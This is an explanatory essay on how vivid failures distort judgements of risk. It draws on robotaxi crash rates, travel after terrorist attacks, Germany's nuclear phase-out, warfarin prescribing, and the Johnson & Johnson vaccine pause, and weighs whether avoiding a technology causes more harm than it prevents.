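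Fear of a technology can fade for the same reason. If passengers avoid robotaxis after a crash and come back two years later, the company may have fixed the fault, or the passengers may have stopped thinking about the crash. You can infer little about the cars from the passengers' return until you check what the company did and how the failure rate has changed.

In *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about catastrophic risks, argued that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody has ever experienced it. He also argued that people treat the small hazards they remember as an upper limit on what can happen, as the managers in Robert Kates's 1962 study of flood plains seemed to do. Protection against small hazards can make matters worse. When a dam stops the regular minor floods, people build houses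 on land that a major flood will still reach.

The argument gives a reason to suspect that people neglect such risks, but it can't show that any particular disaster is likely. Most disasters that people can imagine will never happen. A lack of past cases also doesn't always make people complacent. Films and novels can vividly depict events that have never occurred, which may lead some people to overestimate how likely they are.

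A clean record is evidence against risks that would have shown up in it by now, but it is much weaker evidence about a failure that needs unusual conditions. A robotaxi company might have completed millions of uneventful trips without ever operating during a major earthquake, with the mobile network down and the traffic lights out. Nobody would have a memory of how the cars behave in those conditions, and the average failure rate wouldn't include them.

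### Where the comparison with lotteries fails

Anyone can calculate a lottery's odds from the number of possible combinations, but people have to estimate a robotaxi's accident rate from experience. They therefore need to ask how sure they are of the probability before they ask whether they give it too much weight. A cautious person who seems to overweight a company's figure of one in a million may instead be allowing for the chance that the company is wrong.

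For the same reason, passengers can learn something about the next ride from a crash, even though lottery players learn nothing about the next draw from a win. In the formula for updating on a failure, known odds are like an infinitely long record, which one more case can't change. A robotaxi's record is finite, so a crash can change the estimate of its risk, and it can also reveal a fault that nobody knew about.

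Lottery draws are independent, so a jackpot this week doesn't change the chance of one next week. But technology failures can share a cause, such as a software fault that every car in a fleet has until engineers fix it.

The Texans who went out of their way to buy a ticket at a lucky shop gained nothing by it, whatever the shop's history. But someone who puts off a robotaxi ride for a week after an unexplained crash may avoid a real danger, and can learn more by checking whether the company has found the cause.

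## Compare the technology with what you would use instead

Someone who puts off a robotaxi ride still has to get to work. If they drive instead, they take on the risk of a human driver, which may be greater even if their worries about the robotaxi are justified. You can't judge whether to avoid a technology from its failure rate alone, because you also need the rate for whatever you would use instead.

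Suppose people give up *m* miles of travel by a technology that causes *T* injuries per mile. They cover a share *s* of those miles in some other way, which causes *A* injuries per mile, and don't travel the rest. Then

change in injuries = *m*(*sA* − *T*).

Avoiding the technology causes more injuries than it prevents if *s* is larger than *T*/*A*. For robotaxis compared with human drivers, *T*/*A* is about 0.18 by Waymo's own crash rates. Giving up robotaxis would therefore lead to more injury crashes if human drivers took over more than 18% of the miles, and fewer if nearly everyone stayed at home instead.

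### Flying or driving

*Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) quotes a 2003 calculation that a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles carries about the same risk of death as driving 12 miles. The journey is about 3,000 miles by road, so driving it would carry roughly 250 times the risk.

This comparison also shows how much worse flying would have to get before you should switch. For Boston to Los Angeles, it would have to become 250 times as dangerous. On short journeys the margin is much smaller. If flying became ten times as dangerous, one flight would match 120 miles of driving, and a person with only 100 miles to go would be safer in the car. (This assumes a short flight is as risky as a long one, which is roughly true because most of the danger comes at takeoff and landing.)

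Both rates have changed since 2003, so the 12-mile figure fits the choice people faced then better than it fits a trip today. It is also an average, and a drunk driver would reach the same risk in far fewer miles.

### The roads after September 11

After hijackers crashed four airliners on September 11, 2001, Americans flew less. Airline passenger miles were 20% lower in October than a year earlier, 17% lower in November and 12% lower in December. Gigerenzer wanted to know whether some of the people who avoided flying had driven instead and died on the road.

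Nobody records how many people drive because they don't want to fly, so he looked for a rise in traffic, especially on the rural interstates that people use for long journeys. The table shows how much mileage grew from the same months a year earlier.

| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October–December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
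| April–September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

He then compared fatal crashes in the year after the attacks with the average for the same months of 1996 to 2000. In the months before the attacks, fatal crashes were already about nine a month above that average, so he subtracted nine from each month's excess. That left 317 extra fatal crashes by the end of December and another 1,188 by the following September. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, the total of 1,505 comes to about 1,595 deaths. That is six times the 256 people who died on the four planes, and about half of the roughly 3,000 people the attacks killed in all. His earlier analysis, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), covered only the first three months.

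The extra driving doesn't seem large enough to explain all these deaths. Mileage grew about two percentage points faster than before the attacks, while fatal crashes were about 4% above a baseline of roughly 36,000 a year. If each mile was as dangerous as before, the extra driving accounts for only about half of the extra crashes. The timing also fits the explanation less well than Gigerenzer suggests. After a year, fatal crashes had gone back to their old level, even though rural interstates still carried 3% to 5% more traffic than two years earlier. He writes that traffic had returned to normal by then, but the last row of the table compares it with months when traffic was already high.

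*Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes a more basic objection by Su, Tran and colleagues (2009). American mileage grew by an average of 2.91% a year between 1970 and 2004, so growth of 2.9% after the attacks was ordinary, while growth earlier in 2001 had been unusually slow. Su and colleagues found a significant rise in road deaths only in the Northeast, where people had not driven significantly more. Citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs had also risen there. Su and colleagues concluded that stress had made people drive worse.

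Gigerenzer and a colleague replied in 2012 with a state-by-state analysis. According to Ayton and colleagues, it showed that monthly mileage per person rose by 27.2 miles in the last three months of 2001, compared with an average rise of 9.9 miles in the same months of the previous five years. The increase was largest in states with a lot of highway or a lot of cars for their population. Deaths rose most where driving rose most, and distance from New York made little difference. These patterns support the idea that people drove instead of flying, although stress may still explain why deaths rose more than mileage.

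Even so, people may have avoided flying for reasons other than fear. Airports introduced slower security checks after the attacks, and some travellers may have been avoiding the queues. A critique subtitled *An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* raises another problem with the 2004 article. An ecological fallacy is a conclusion about individuals drawn from figures for a whole group. National totals can show fewer air passengers and more road deaths without showing that the people who died would otherwise have flown.

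More people died on American roads in the year after the September 11 attacks than in a typical earlier year. The number who died because they avoided flying is much less certain, with estimates as high as 2,300.

### Trains in Madrid and London

On March 11, 2004, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (2005), by López-Rousseau, tested whether Spaniards had reacted as Americans had. Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but road traffic and fatal crashes also fell, so *s* in the formula was close to zero.

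Several differences between the countries could explain this. Spaniards relied less on cars and had good public transport to go back to, and they had lived with terrorist attacks for decades. With only two countries to compare, it's impossible to tell which of these mattered.

In London, some people did switch to a more dangerous way of traveling, cycling, after bombs on three Underground trains and a bus killed 52 people on July 7, 2005. Ayton and colleagues fitted a trend to earlier years for each part of the year, extended it to 2005, and compared the prediction with what happened. In the nine months after the bombings, people made 7.1% fewer Underground journeys than expected, and counts of cyclists on main roads were 10.6% higher than expected. In the second half of 2005, 1,604 cyclists were injured or killed, 214 more than predicted. Car casualties did not rise, perhaps because driving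 into central London was expensive and only 11% of the people who worked there drove in.

The excess may be smaller than 214. Cyclist casualties were already 2.8% above the prediction in the first half of the year, before the bombings. If the prediction for the second half was too low by the same proportion, the excess was about 175 casualties.

The risk of switching also depends on the alternative. Ayton and colleagues quote death rates for London in 2004 of 152.7 per billion trips by bicycle, 9.44 by Underground and 4.89 by bus. Cycling was about 16 times as deadly per trip as the Underground, and the gap was wider for ordinary passengers, since most deaths on the Underground were suicides or followed trespassing on the line. A person who switched from the Underground to the bus probably faced no greater risk, even though one of the bombs had been on a bus.

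Nearly all of the 214 extra casualties must have been injuries, because at London's usual ratio of deaths to injuries among cyclists, about one would have been a death. The switch did harm, but far less than the bombings.

### Nuclear plants after Fukushima

The accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011 led Germany to close eight of its seventeen reactors within months and two more by 2017. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) estimated what replaced the lost nuclear power. They used hourly records of supply, demand, weather and prices to predict how much electricity each German power plant would produce with and without the phase-out.

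The phase-out cut nuclear output by an average of 53.2 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more, gas plants produced 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2. The phase-out cost an estimated total of about $12.2 billion a year, in 2017 dollars.

| Yearly effect of the phase-out | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
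| Higher costs of producing and importing electricity | 1.6 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower risk of nuclear accidents and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |

The first row represents more than 1,100 deaths a year, valued at $7.9 million each. Jarvis and colleagues checked this estimate with a second method, based on readings from pollution monitors near the plants, which gave $4.3 billion, or about 540 deaths. They preferred the higher figure because it covers more pollutants and accounts better for how pollution travels. The total depends as much on the value assigned to a life as on the method. The OECD's value for Germany, about $3 million, would reduce the first row to about $3.3 billion without changing the number of deaths.

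The published version of the paper (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) gave a lower estimate of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution deaths. But the Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* notes that the air pollution estimate leaves out people in neighbouring countries, so the true toll may be higher.

It also notes that the benefit of closing the reactors depends on how likely you think an accident is. You can calculate how often accidents would have to happen for closure to break even. Jarvis and colleagues quote estimates that Fukushima will cost Japan between $330 billion and $750 billion. If closing the ten German reactors costs $12 billion a year, it would pay for itself by preventing one accident of that size every 28 to 63 years. If it costs €3 billion a year, preventing one every 100 to 220 years would be enough. Both rates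 imply a far higher risk than the studies Jarvis and colleagues cite, which put the combined cost of accidents and waste at €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour, or at most about €0.2 billion a year for the lost output. The published paper concludes that policymakers would have to "significantly overestimate" the risk or cost of an accident for the phase-out to be worthwhile.

That conclusion depends on what would have happened otherwise. Around 2000, Germany had planned to close all its reactors by 2022, and the government had postponed this only shortly before Fukushima. Some reactors might have closed by 2017 anyway. The researchers tested a case in which the phase-out encouraged more wind and solar power, which reduced the yearly cost to $10.4 billion. The cost would have been far lower still if clean electricity had replaced all the nuclear output, because most of the harm came from burning coal.

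When Japan closed its reactors after Fukushima, part of the response was to use less electricity. Jarvis and colleagues cite Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), who found that the closures raised electricity prices, which led people to use less energy and substantially increased deaths in very cold weather. The estimate depends on both the effect of the closures on prices and the effect of prices on deaths, so an error in either affects the result. The finding also shows a limit of the formula above, which treats miles that people don't travel as harmless, because that may be true of a skipped ride but often isn't true of going without heating.

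### Doctors who saw a patient bleed

Studies of whole countries can't show who remembered what. Medical records come closer, because they show which doctor had a patient harmed and what that doctor did next.

Warfarin lowers the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a kind of irregular heartbeat, but it can cause serious bleeding. A doctor therefore has to compare the bleeds the drug may cause with the strokes it may prevent. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) studied doctors in Ontario who had a patient bleed while taking warfarin. They matched patients the same doctor had treated before and after the bleed, and found that the later patients had 21% lower odds of getting the drug. A doctor who had been prescribing it to half of such patients would then prescribe it to about 44%.

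The 95% interval runs from 38% lower odds to no change, so the effect could be very small. If the effect is real, it is hard to justify as learning, because doctors already know that warfarin causes bleeding, and one more case should hardly change the risk estimate of a doctor who has treated many patients.

By the same logic, a stroke in a patient who was not taking warfarin should lead doctors to prescribe it more. Choudhry and colleagues concluded that such strokes may not affect prescribing, though failing to find an effect doesn't prove there is none. If doctors prescribe warfarin less after a bleed but no more after a stroke, prescribing will keep falling until too few patients are taking the drug.

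### Fear or memory

People may avoid something after a disaster for reasons other than the availability heuristic. They may estimate the risk correctly and still dread it. Slovic's 1987 article on risk perception summarised studies in which people rated hazards on qualities such as how controllable, catastrophic and familiar they were. People thought the hazards they dreaded were riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly, largely regardless of how many people those hazards killed each year. Unfamiliar hazards also tended to worry them. People dread nuclear power and find it unfamiliar, but neither is true of driving.

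Gigerenzer contrasts the reaction to September 11 with the reaction to medical errors, which by one estimate killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients in the United States every year. Few people avoid hospitals after learning this. He offers the contrast as evidence that people fear many deaths at once more than the same number spread over time. But people have a simpler reason to keep going to hospital, since avoiding it would leave their illness untreated.

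He considers three explanations for dread. People may have evolved to fear events that could wipe out much of a small group, they may not know the actual risks, or they may feel safer when they are in control. He finds none of these sufficient on its own. Control, for example, doesn't explain why car passengers usually aren't afraid, since they have little more control than plane passengers.

Sunstein has proposed a related idea called probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong feelings, people focus on how bad it would be and ignore the odds. They might then avoid a one-in-a-million risk almost as strongly as a one-in-a-thousand risk.

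If availability explains why people avoid planes, they should overestimate the chance of a crash. If dread explains it, their estimates could be accurate. If probability neglect explains it, their choices should hardly change when the odds do. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask travellers for their estimates, or give them different odds and watch what they choose.

The studies of September 11, Madrid and London did neither. Each attack was both easy to remember and terrifying, so either explanation predicts that people would avoid the planes or trains. The return to normal doesn't show which explanation is right, because fear and memories both fade. The clearest difference between these cases was how people could travel instead.

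The German study can't separate the explanations either, since it measured power plants and not beliefs. Jarvis and colleagues cite research by Slovic and others suggesting that the average person greatly overestimates the likelihood of a nuclear accident and the number of deaths. Availability could explain this, but dread could also have inflated the estimates. A recent memory can't fully explain German opposition to nuclear power, because Germans had been protesting against it since the 1970s, and 81% still supported the phase-out four years after Fukushima.

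Choudhry's study comes closest. A bleed and a stroke are both serious, and a doctor could presumably remember either one, so ease of recall alone should have affected prescribing in both cases. The difference may be that doctors feel responsible for a bleed when they prescribed the drug, but attribute a stroke in an untreated patient to the disease. However, it is also easier to link a bleed to warfarin than a stroke to the lack of it, and the study did not survey the doctors about what they remembered or felt.

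The Swiss study of causes of death separates fear from memory better, because participants estimated how common each cause was and also said how much they would spend to prevent a death. Dread mattered more to their spending answers than to their frequency estimates.

### How much safer people want driverless cars to be

Most people want a driverless car to be much safer than a human driver before they accept it, according to research reviewed by Rafe and Das (2026) in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI*. If people compared only failure rates, they would accept one that was slightly safer. In experiments by Liu and colleagues (2020), people did not accept automated cars that were only as safe as human drivers, and wanted them to be substantially safer. Shariff and colleagues (2021) attributed such demands to a distrust of algorithms, greater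 outrage when a machine causes the harm, and a preference for having a human in charge even when the outcome is the same.

Many people also compare the car with their own driving. Nees (2019) found that most people rate themselves as above-average drivers, so a car that beats the average driver doesn't impress them. Slovic and colleagues had suggested that such confidence arises because bad drivers speed and tailgate on trip after trip without an accident, which seems to prove their skill, and because the crashes in the news happen to other people.

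*Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) treats drivers' confidence that they are safer than average as an illusion that slows the adoption of safer cars. Some of it surely is, but most drivers can be safer than average if a minority cause many of the crashes. Suppose 10% of drivers cause half of all crashes and everyone drives the same distance. The other 90% then have a crash rate 44% below the average. For them, a robotaxi with the average crash rate would be 1.8 times as dangerous as driving themselves.

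A good driver can reasonably want a self-driving car to be safer than the average driver before switching to one. That is a poor reason to ban robotaxis, because a ban would also affect people who would otherwise ride with worse drivers, and anyone those drivers might hit. Agarwal and De Freitas (2024) found that people want less automation for themselves than for others because they think well of their own driving. Hulse and colleagues (2018) found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did, perhaps because they have more to fear from human drivers.

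Rafe and Das asked whether people who worry about the drivers around them are more willing to trust a machine. They used a national Pew Research Center survey in which 49% of Americans said people in their area were driving less safely than five years earlier. Greater concern about local driving was linked to slightly higher ratings of AI as a driver, but also to less enthusiasm about AI in general, which lowered those ratings. The two effects nearly cancelled out. The survey questioned people only once, so it can't show that either attitude caused the other. Still, it suggests that reminding people how badly humans drive may not be enough to make them accept robotaxis.

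### Consent, control and the cost of delay

People can demand extra safety without misjudging the risk, because they may think it matters who bears the danger, who can do something about it, and who answers for it afterwards. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but KitKat's neighbours didn't choose to have it on their street. A driver can slow down in the rain, while a robotaxi passenger has to trust the software. If a drunk driver kills a child, the family can see that person in court, but if software does it, they may face a company that is reluctant to share its data, as Cruise was.

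These objections rest on values, so crash statistics can't refute them, but we should also ask whether they apply to human drivers. Pedestrians never consented to human drivers either, and a passenger in an ordinary taxi has no more control than one in a robotaxi. The complaint about blame applies more specifically to machines, and legislators could address it by making the company liable and requiring it to hand over its records. This would work better than asking for a lower crash rate, which would leave it just as unclear who is responsible for the remaining crashes.

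Uncertainty is another good reason to ask for a margin. If you think a company's crash rate could be twice what it reports, the reported rate has to be at most half the human rate for you to be confident that its cars are no worse. This part of the margin should shrink as independent evidence accumulates.

Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, argues that more people will die if we wait to adopt driverless cars. His example is a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that left traffic lights dark across a third of the city. Waymo's cars treated the dark lights as four-way stops, but some also sent remote staff requests for confirmation, which arrived faster than the staff could answer them. Cars stopped in the road, people filmed them, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. According to Waymo, its cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day without a crash or an injury. Slotkin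 points out that about 115 Americans die in crashes on an average day, and that those deaths did not make the news.

His comparison is fair as far as deaths go, although the estimate of 36,640 road deaths for 2025 that Rafe and Das quote comes to about 100 a day. But he is too quick to treat the reaction to the power cut as a double standard. The power cut revealed a weakness that ordinary driving had not, and in that sort of emergency a blocked road could delay an ambulance, so a hearing was a reasonable response.

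Delay can still lead to many deaths. Suppose driverless cars could take over a tenth of American driving with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers. At the 2025 level of road deaths, that would prevent about 730 deaths a year. If the public insisted on an 80% reduction first, and engineers needed five years to achieve it, the wait would lead to about 3,700 more deaths. Supporters of the stricter standard have to think that consent, control or accountability justifies those deaths, or that releasing the cars early would cause a worse problem, such as a fault that spreads through the whole fleet.

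The calculation is still hypothetical, because robotaxis have not driven enough miles to show that they reduce deaths. But Waymo's injury record is already good enough that keeping its cars out of a city where they could operate probably means more people get hurt.

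## Methods that correct the judgement, and how well they work

People can read an injury rate like Waymo's and still base their decision on an accident they remember. Psychologists have tested several ways to prevent this, mostly in decisions about medical treatments, where patients often have both a success rate and someone's story to consider.

Warning people about the bias seems to do little. When Lichtenstein and colleagues warned students in their study of causes of death, the students' judgements did not improve. One likely reason is that the warning described the direction of the error but not its size. For example, diabetes killed 95 times as many Americans as syphilis. Students in the original experiment put the ratio at 2.4. Students who had read the warning put it at 9.7, still only about a tenth of the true ratio, and this was one of the pairs on which they did best.

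### Charts that show every case

In *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) tested a pictograph, a chart that shows each patient as a small figure. They asked prospective jurors at a Philadelphia courthouse and travellers at a Detroit airport to imagine having angina and choose between bypass surgery and balloon angioplasty. Everyone read the cure rates and stories from invented patients. The share of successful stories matched the cure rates for only some of the participants.

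| How the cure rates appeared | Chose bypass when stories matched the rates | Chose bypass when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 41% | 20% |
| Pictograph and quiz | 38% | 44% |

Misleading stories halved the share of people who chose bypass when the information was in prose, but made no significant difference when it came with the pictograph and quiz. The published test statistics imply roughly 140 people in each group, so chance is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two rows. A second study tested the pictograph and a quiz separately. The quiz made almost no difference (27% chose bypass with it and 28% without), while the pictograph raised the share from 27% to 40%.

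A larger, more recent experiment is less encouraging. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024) describes telling 1,539 people about an invented trial in which vitamin B-12 injections worked for 87.3% of 1,000 headache patients. Some also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches persisted. Jamie was already counted in the 12.7% of failures, so the story added no information. Some people saw a chart of 100 figures, with one circled for those who had also read the story, to show that Jamie was part of the trial.

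On the study's statistical scale, the story lowered belief in the injections by 1.49 and the chart raised it by 1.02. The story lowered belief by the same amount with or without the chart, although the margin of error means the chart could have weakened the story's effect by up to a third. The chart offset about two thirds of that effect by making the injections look better to everyone, whether or not they saw the story. People who saw both still trusted the injections less than people who saw neither.

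The pictograph in Fagerlin's second study could have worked in the same way, by making bypass more attractive in general. The first study fits that explanation less well, because when the stories were representative, bypass was no more popular with the pictograph and quiz than with prose. Jamie's story gave no proportion of successes, and perhaps a chart helps most when it can correct a wrong proportion in a set of stories.

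A chart can also change people's beliefs without changing their decisions. *The Role of Information Visualisation and Anecdotal Evidence* reports a survey of medical students in which a chart reduced the effect of stories on judgements of how well a heart pill works, but did not reliably reduce their effect on willingness to prescribe it.

These results may not carry over to rare failures. A chart of 100 figures can show a failure rate of 12.7%, but if the rate were one in a million, you would need 10,000 such charts to show a single failure. Participants also made their choices in the same session in which they saw the chart. Graeber and his co-authors found that statistics fade from memory faster than stories, so the benefit of a chart might shrink by the next day.

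### Numbers, balanced stories and first-hand use

Stating the number of cases at least keeps people from having to guess it. When American health agencies paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's covid vaccine in April 2021, an official web page mentioned "a small number of reports" of a rare blood clot, without saying that there had been six. Mishra and Dexter (2024), in *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*, asked two groups of unvaccinated adults to guess the number after reading the page. In the group with neutral or negative views of covid vaccines, 69% guessed 100 or more, as did 47% of the less sceptical group. Nobody in the survey was shown the true number, so the results can't show how much it would have reassured people.

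Risks stated as frequencies, such as "1 in 10,000", are easier to compare when they have the same denominator. Someone comparing 3 in 10,000 with 20 in 100,000 may notice that 20 is more than 3 and miss that the second risk is lower. Writing the first as 30 in 100,000 makes the difference clearer, though a reader who understands both figures may still be swayed by a story.

Adding a success story to balance a failure story works poorly. In another of Line's experiments, with 431 people, a story about a patient whom the injections had helped did not reliably cancel the effect of the failure story. Telling one story of each kind also misrepresents the odds. A fair sample would include about seven successes for each failure at a success rate of 87.3%, and perhaps a million for a robotaxi. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write patient leaflets,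 describes a study in which those who read no patient stories were the most likely to choose bypass surgery (58%). Leaving stories out may therefore be better than balancing them, but that is impossible once a failure is in the news.

A person who has already heard the story can argue against it, for example by taking a minute to ask why this case might be unusual. Giberson's *When Stories Compete with Statistics for Attention, Stories Win* describes an accounting study in which encouraging counterarguments, or a more scientific outlook, reduced an anecdote's influence.

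Trying the product yourself is a poor way to check for a rare risk. Your uses would probably go well whether the product was safe or dangerous, as would the commuter's ten years of robotaxi rides.

### What companies and regulators can publish

Most robotaxi companies don't release their mileage, so readers can't use it. Teoh and colleagues propose requiring every company to report mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately.

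Teoh and colleagues also want driverless crashes recorded the same way as ordinary ones. The federal reports grade injuries as minor, moderate or serious, while police databases use a scale from no injury to death, so a "minor" injury in one may not match any grade in the other. They would also add standard descriptions of damage, a label for the most complete report on each crash, and limits on redaction, since companies had redacted part of nearly every description and all of some. Waymo supports better reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*, and an industry association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation in Congress has stalled.

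### Deciding in advance when to pause

A regulator can also decide, before any accident, how many failures would lead it to stop a product. Otherwise the company can dismiss five failures as few, or people can base the decision on one terrible photograph.

If a regulator accepts one serious failure per million uses, and people use the product two million times a month, a product that just meets the standard will average two failures a month, but some months will have more by chance.

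| Pause after this many failures in a month | Chance of a needless pause in a given month | Chance of at least one in a year | Chance of catching a product five times as dangerous in its first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 84% | 99% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 18% | 93% |

Pausing at four failures would almost certainly interrupt an acceptable product within a year, for a small gain in catching bad ones. The right threshold depends on how much harm a pause does compared with a month of undetected danger. The count should not be the only trigger for a pause, because a single failure can reveal a fault shared by a whole fleet or show that the company has been hiding other failures.

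### The Johnson & Johnson pause

The vaccine pause shows how much a regulator can learn by stopping to investigate. On April 13, 2021, the agencies acted on six cases of a rare brain clot among about 6.8 million recipients (Advisory Board, 2021), or 0.9 per million. Ten days later, a committee of outside advisers had much more detailed data, described in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021). Doctors had confirmed 15 cases in 7.98 million doses, including some with clots in other parts of the body. The average rate was 1.9 per million, but it was 11.8 per million for women aged 30 to 39, and no cases had been reported among men since the vaccine's release.

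The committee compared this risk with the risk of covid. For every million doses given to women aged 18 to 49, it expected the vaccine to cause seven cases of the clotting syndrome and prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from covid. For women of 50 and over, it expected one case and 394 deaths prevented. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccinating all adults, with a warning. The four who voted against wanted stronger language about the risk to younger women.

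Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, later counted 54 cases among people vaccinated by the end of August 2021, or 3.8 per million doses. Eight of these patients died. Thirty-nine of the 54 had received the vaccine before the pause, a rate of about five per million doses. That was several times the rate the agencies could see on April 13, partly because some patients had not yet fallen ill. Seventeen of the 54 were men, so the early impression that only women were at risk was wrong. In December 2021, when other vaccines were plentiful, the committee voted 15 to 0 to recommend those instead, though it still judged Johnson & Johnson's vaccine better than none.

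The pause badly damaged the vaccine's reputation. MacNeil and colleagues cite surveys in which willingness to take it fell from 49% to 19%, while 56% to 68% remained willing to take the other types. It is harder to establish whether the pause put people off covid vaccination altogether.

Most surveys suggest that the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations didn't increase vaccine hesitancy. The COVID States Project's *Assessing the impact of the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine use* found no rise, even among people surveyed both before and after the pause. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) found no significant change in the trend, though people who were already hesitant worried more about safety. Its data ended less than two weeks after the pause began.

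Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome*, surveyed 56,193 unvaccinated people. The share who were hesitant was rising by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause, rose by 0.4 points a day during it, and then levelled off. Some of the rise would have happened without anyone changing their mind, because willing people were getting vaccinated and leaving the group. But among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling and rose only during the pause, which suggests that the pause temporarily made some people more hesitant.

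In a Stanford undergraduate thesis, *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, Kohler (2022) reached the opposite conclusion. Kohler estimated that the pause reduced first doses by 1.2 million a week across all manufacturers, so that 11 million fewer Americans had been vaccinated by mid-June, with up to 500 more deaths from covid. That estimate depends on a model of how fast vaccinations would have continued without the pause. The COVID States Project expected vaccinations to slow anyway, as the people most eager to be vaccinated got their doses.

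A comparison group helps with this problem, and Europe provided one in March 2021, when some countries paused the AstraZeneca vaccine and others didn't. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused with nine that carried on. Uptake of a first dose of any covid vaccine was about half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, which was not statistically significant. But the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points, and people in the other nine countries had heard the news too. Kohler's 11 million people are about 3% of Americans, so a loss of that size could have gone undetected in the European data. The evidence suggests that pausing had a small effect on overall uptake, but it doesn't rule out an effect that led to deaths.

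### When a large number of uses hides a defect

Asking for the number of uses gives companies an opening, because dividing by millions of easy uses can make a dangerous fault look negligible.

Separating failures by severity is one protection. According to *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, 97% of the processed reports of side effects were not serious, but the reports also included 17 events consistent with the clotting syndrome. Someone who saw only the total could correctly conclude that nearly all the side effects were mild and still miss the clotting cases. Safety claims also need to specify the outcome they measure. Axios quotes Waymo's claim that its cars are "more than 10 times safer" than the average driver. By Waymo's own figures, they have about 17 times fewer crashes with serious injuries, while the IIHS study found about five times fewer crashes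 with any injury.

Rates for subgroups can reveal a fault that the average conceals, as they did for women in their thirties. They can also mislead, because each is based on fewer cases. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than for human drivers, but the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. If you examine 20 subgroups in which nothing is wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly worse than normal. A bad subgroup rate is a reason to collect more data on that group, and to act sooner if there is a plausible cause.

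Neither check helps if the company controls the records. For the vaccine, government doctors reviewed the medical files and decided which cases counted. For cars, police reports and insurance claims can show crashes that a company has left out or played down.

### One invented failure, from headline to decision

Rosa fills 12 prescriptions a year for thyroid tablets through a pharmacy app. One morning she reads the headline "Pharmacy app sends grandfather the wrong heart pills". The grandfather is in hospital. The app, the people and all the numbers in this example are made up.

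She finds five articles, but they all quote the same interview with the man's family. The regulator's records list a second hospital admission that no newspaper covered, which brings the number of known cases to two.

Before looking up anything else, Rosa writes down her guess that one prescription in 1,000 puts somebody in hospital. She can picture the grandfather clearly, but she can't recall any of her own 30 deliveries.

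Investigators trace both errors to a label printer in the app's warehouse. No other company uses that printer, so the errors are evidence about this app, not about online pharmacies in general. Rosa therefore needs to know how many prescriptions this app has sent.

The company says that 99.99% of its 10 million prescriptions arrived without a complaint. That leaves 1,000 complaints, mostly about late parcels. Rosa sets these aside because she is worried about ending up in hospital. If her first guess had been right, there would have been 10,000 hospital admissions. High-street pharmacies, which report to the same regulator under the same rules, cause one admission per million prescriptions.

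Until now she had assumed, without much evidence, that the app was about as safe as a high-street pharmacy. She treats that belief as if it were a record of 0.1 admissions in 100,000 prescriptions, and adds the two cases and the app's prescriptions to it. The table shows the result, and what it would have been if the app had sent only 10,000 prescriptions.

| | 10 million prescriptions | 10,000 prescriptions |
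|---|---|---|
| Admissions per million, from the app's record alone | 0.2 | 200 |
| 95% interval | 0.02 to 0.7 | 24 to 720 |
| Estimate including Rosa's earlier belief | 0.21 | 19 |
| Her yearly risk with the app | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 4,400 |
| Her yearly risk with a high-street pharmacy | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 83,000 |
| Decision | Stay, and check the label on each packet | Switch to the pharmacy for now |

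Rosa still feels uneasy about a risk of 1 in 400,000 across 10 million prescriptions. But she has never worried about the pharmacy, where the risk is almost five times as high, so she gives the feeling little weight. She also makes sure she isn't tempted to stop taking the tablets, which would be worse than getting them either way.

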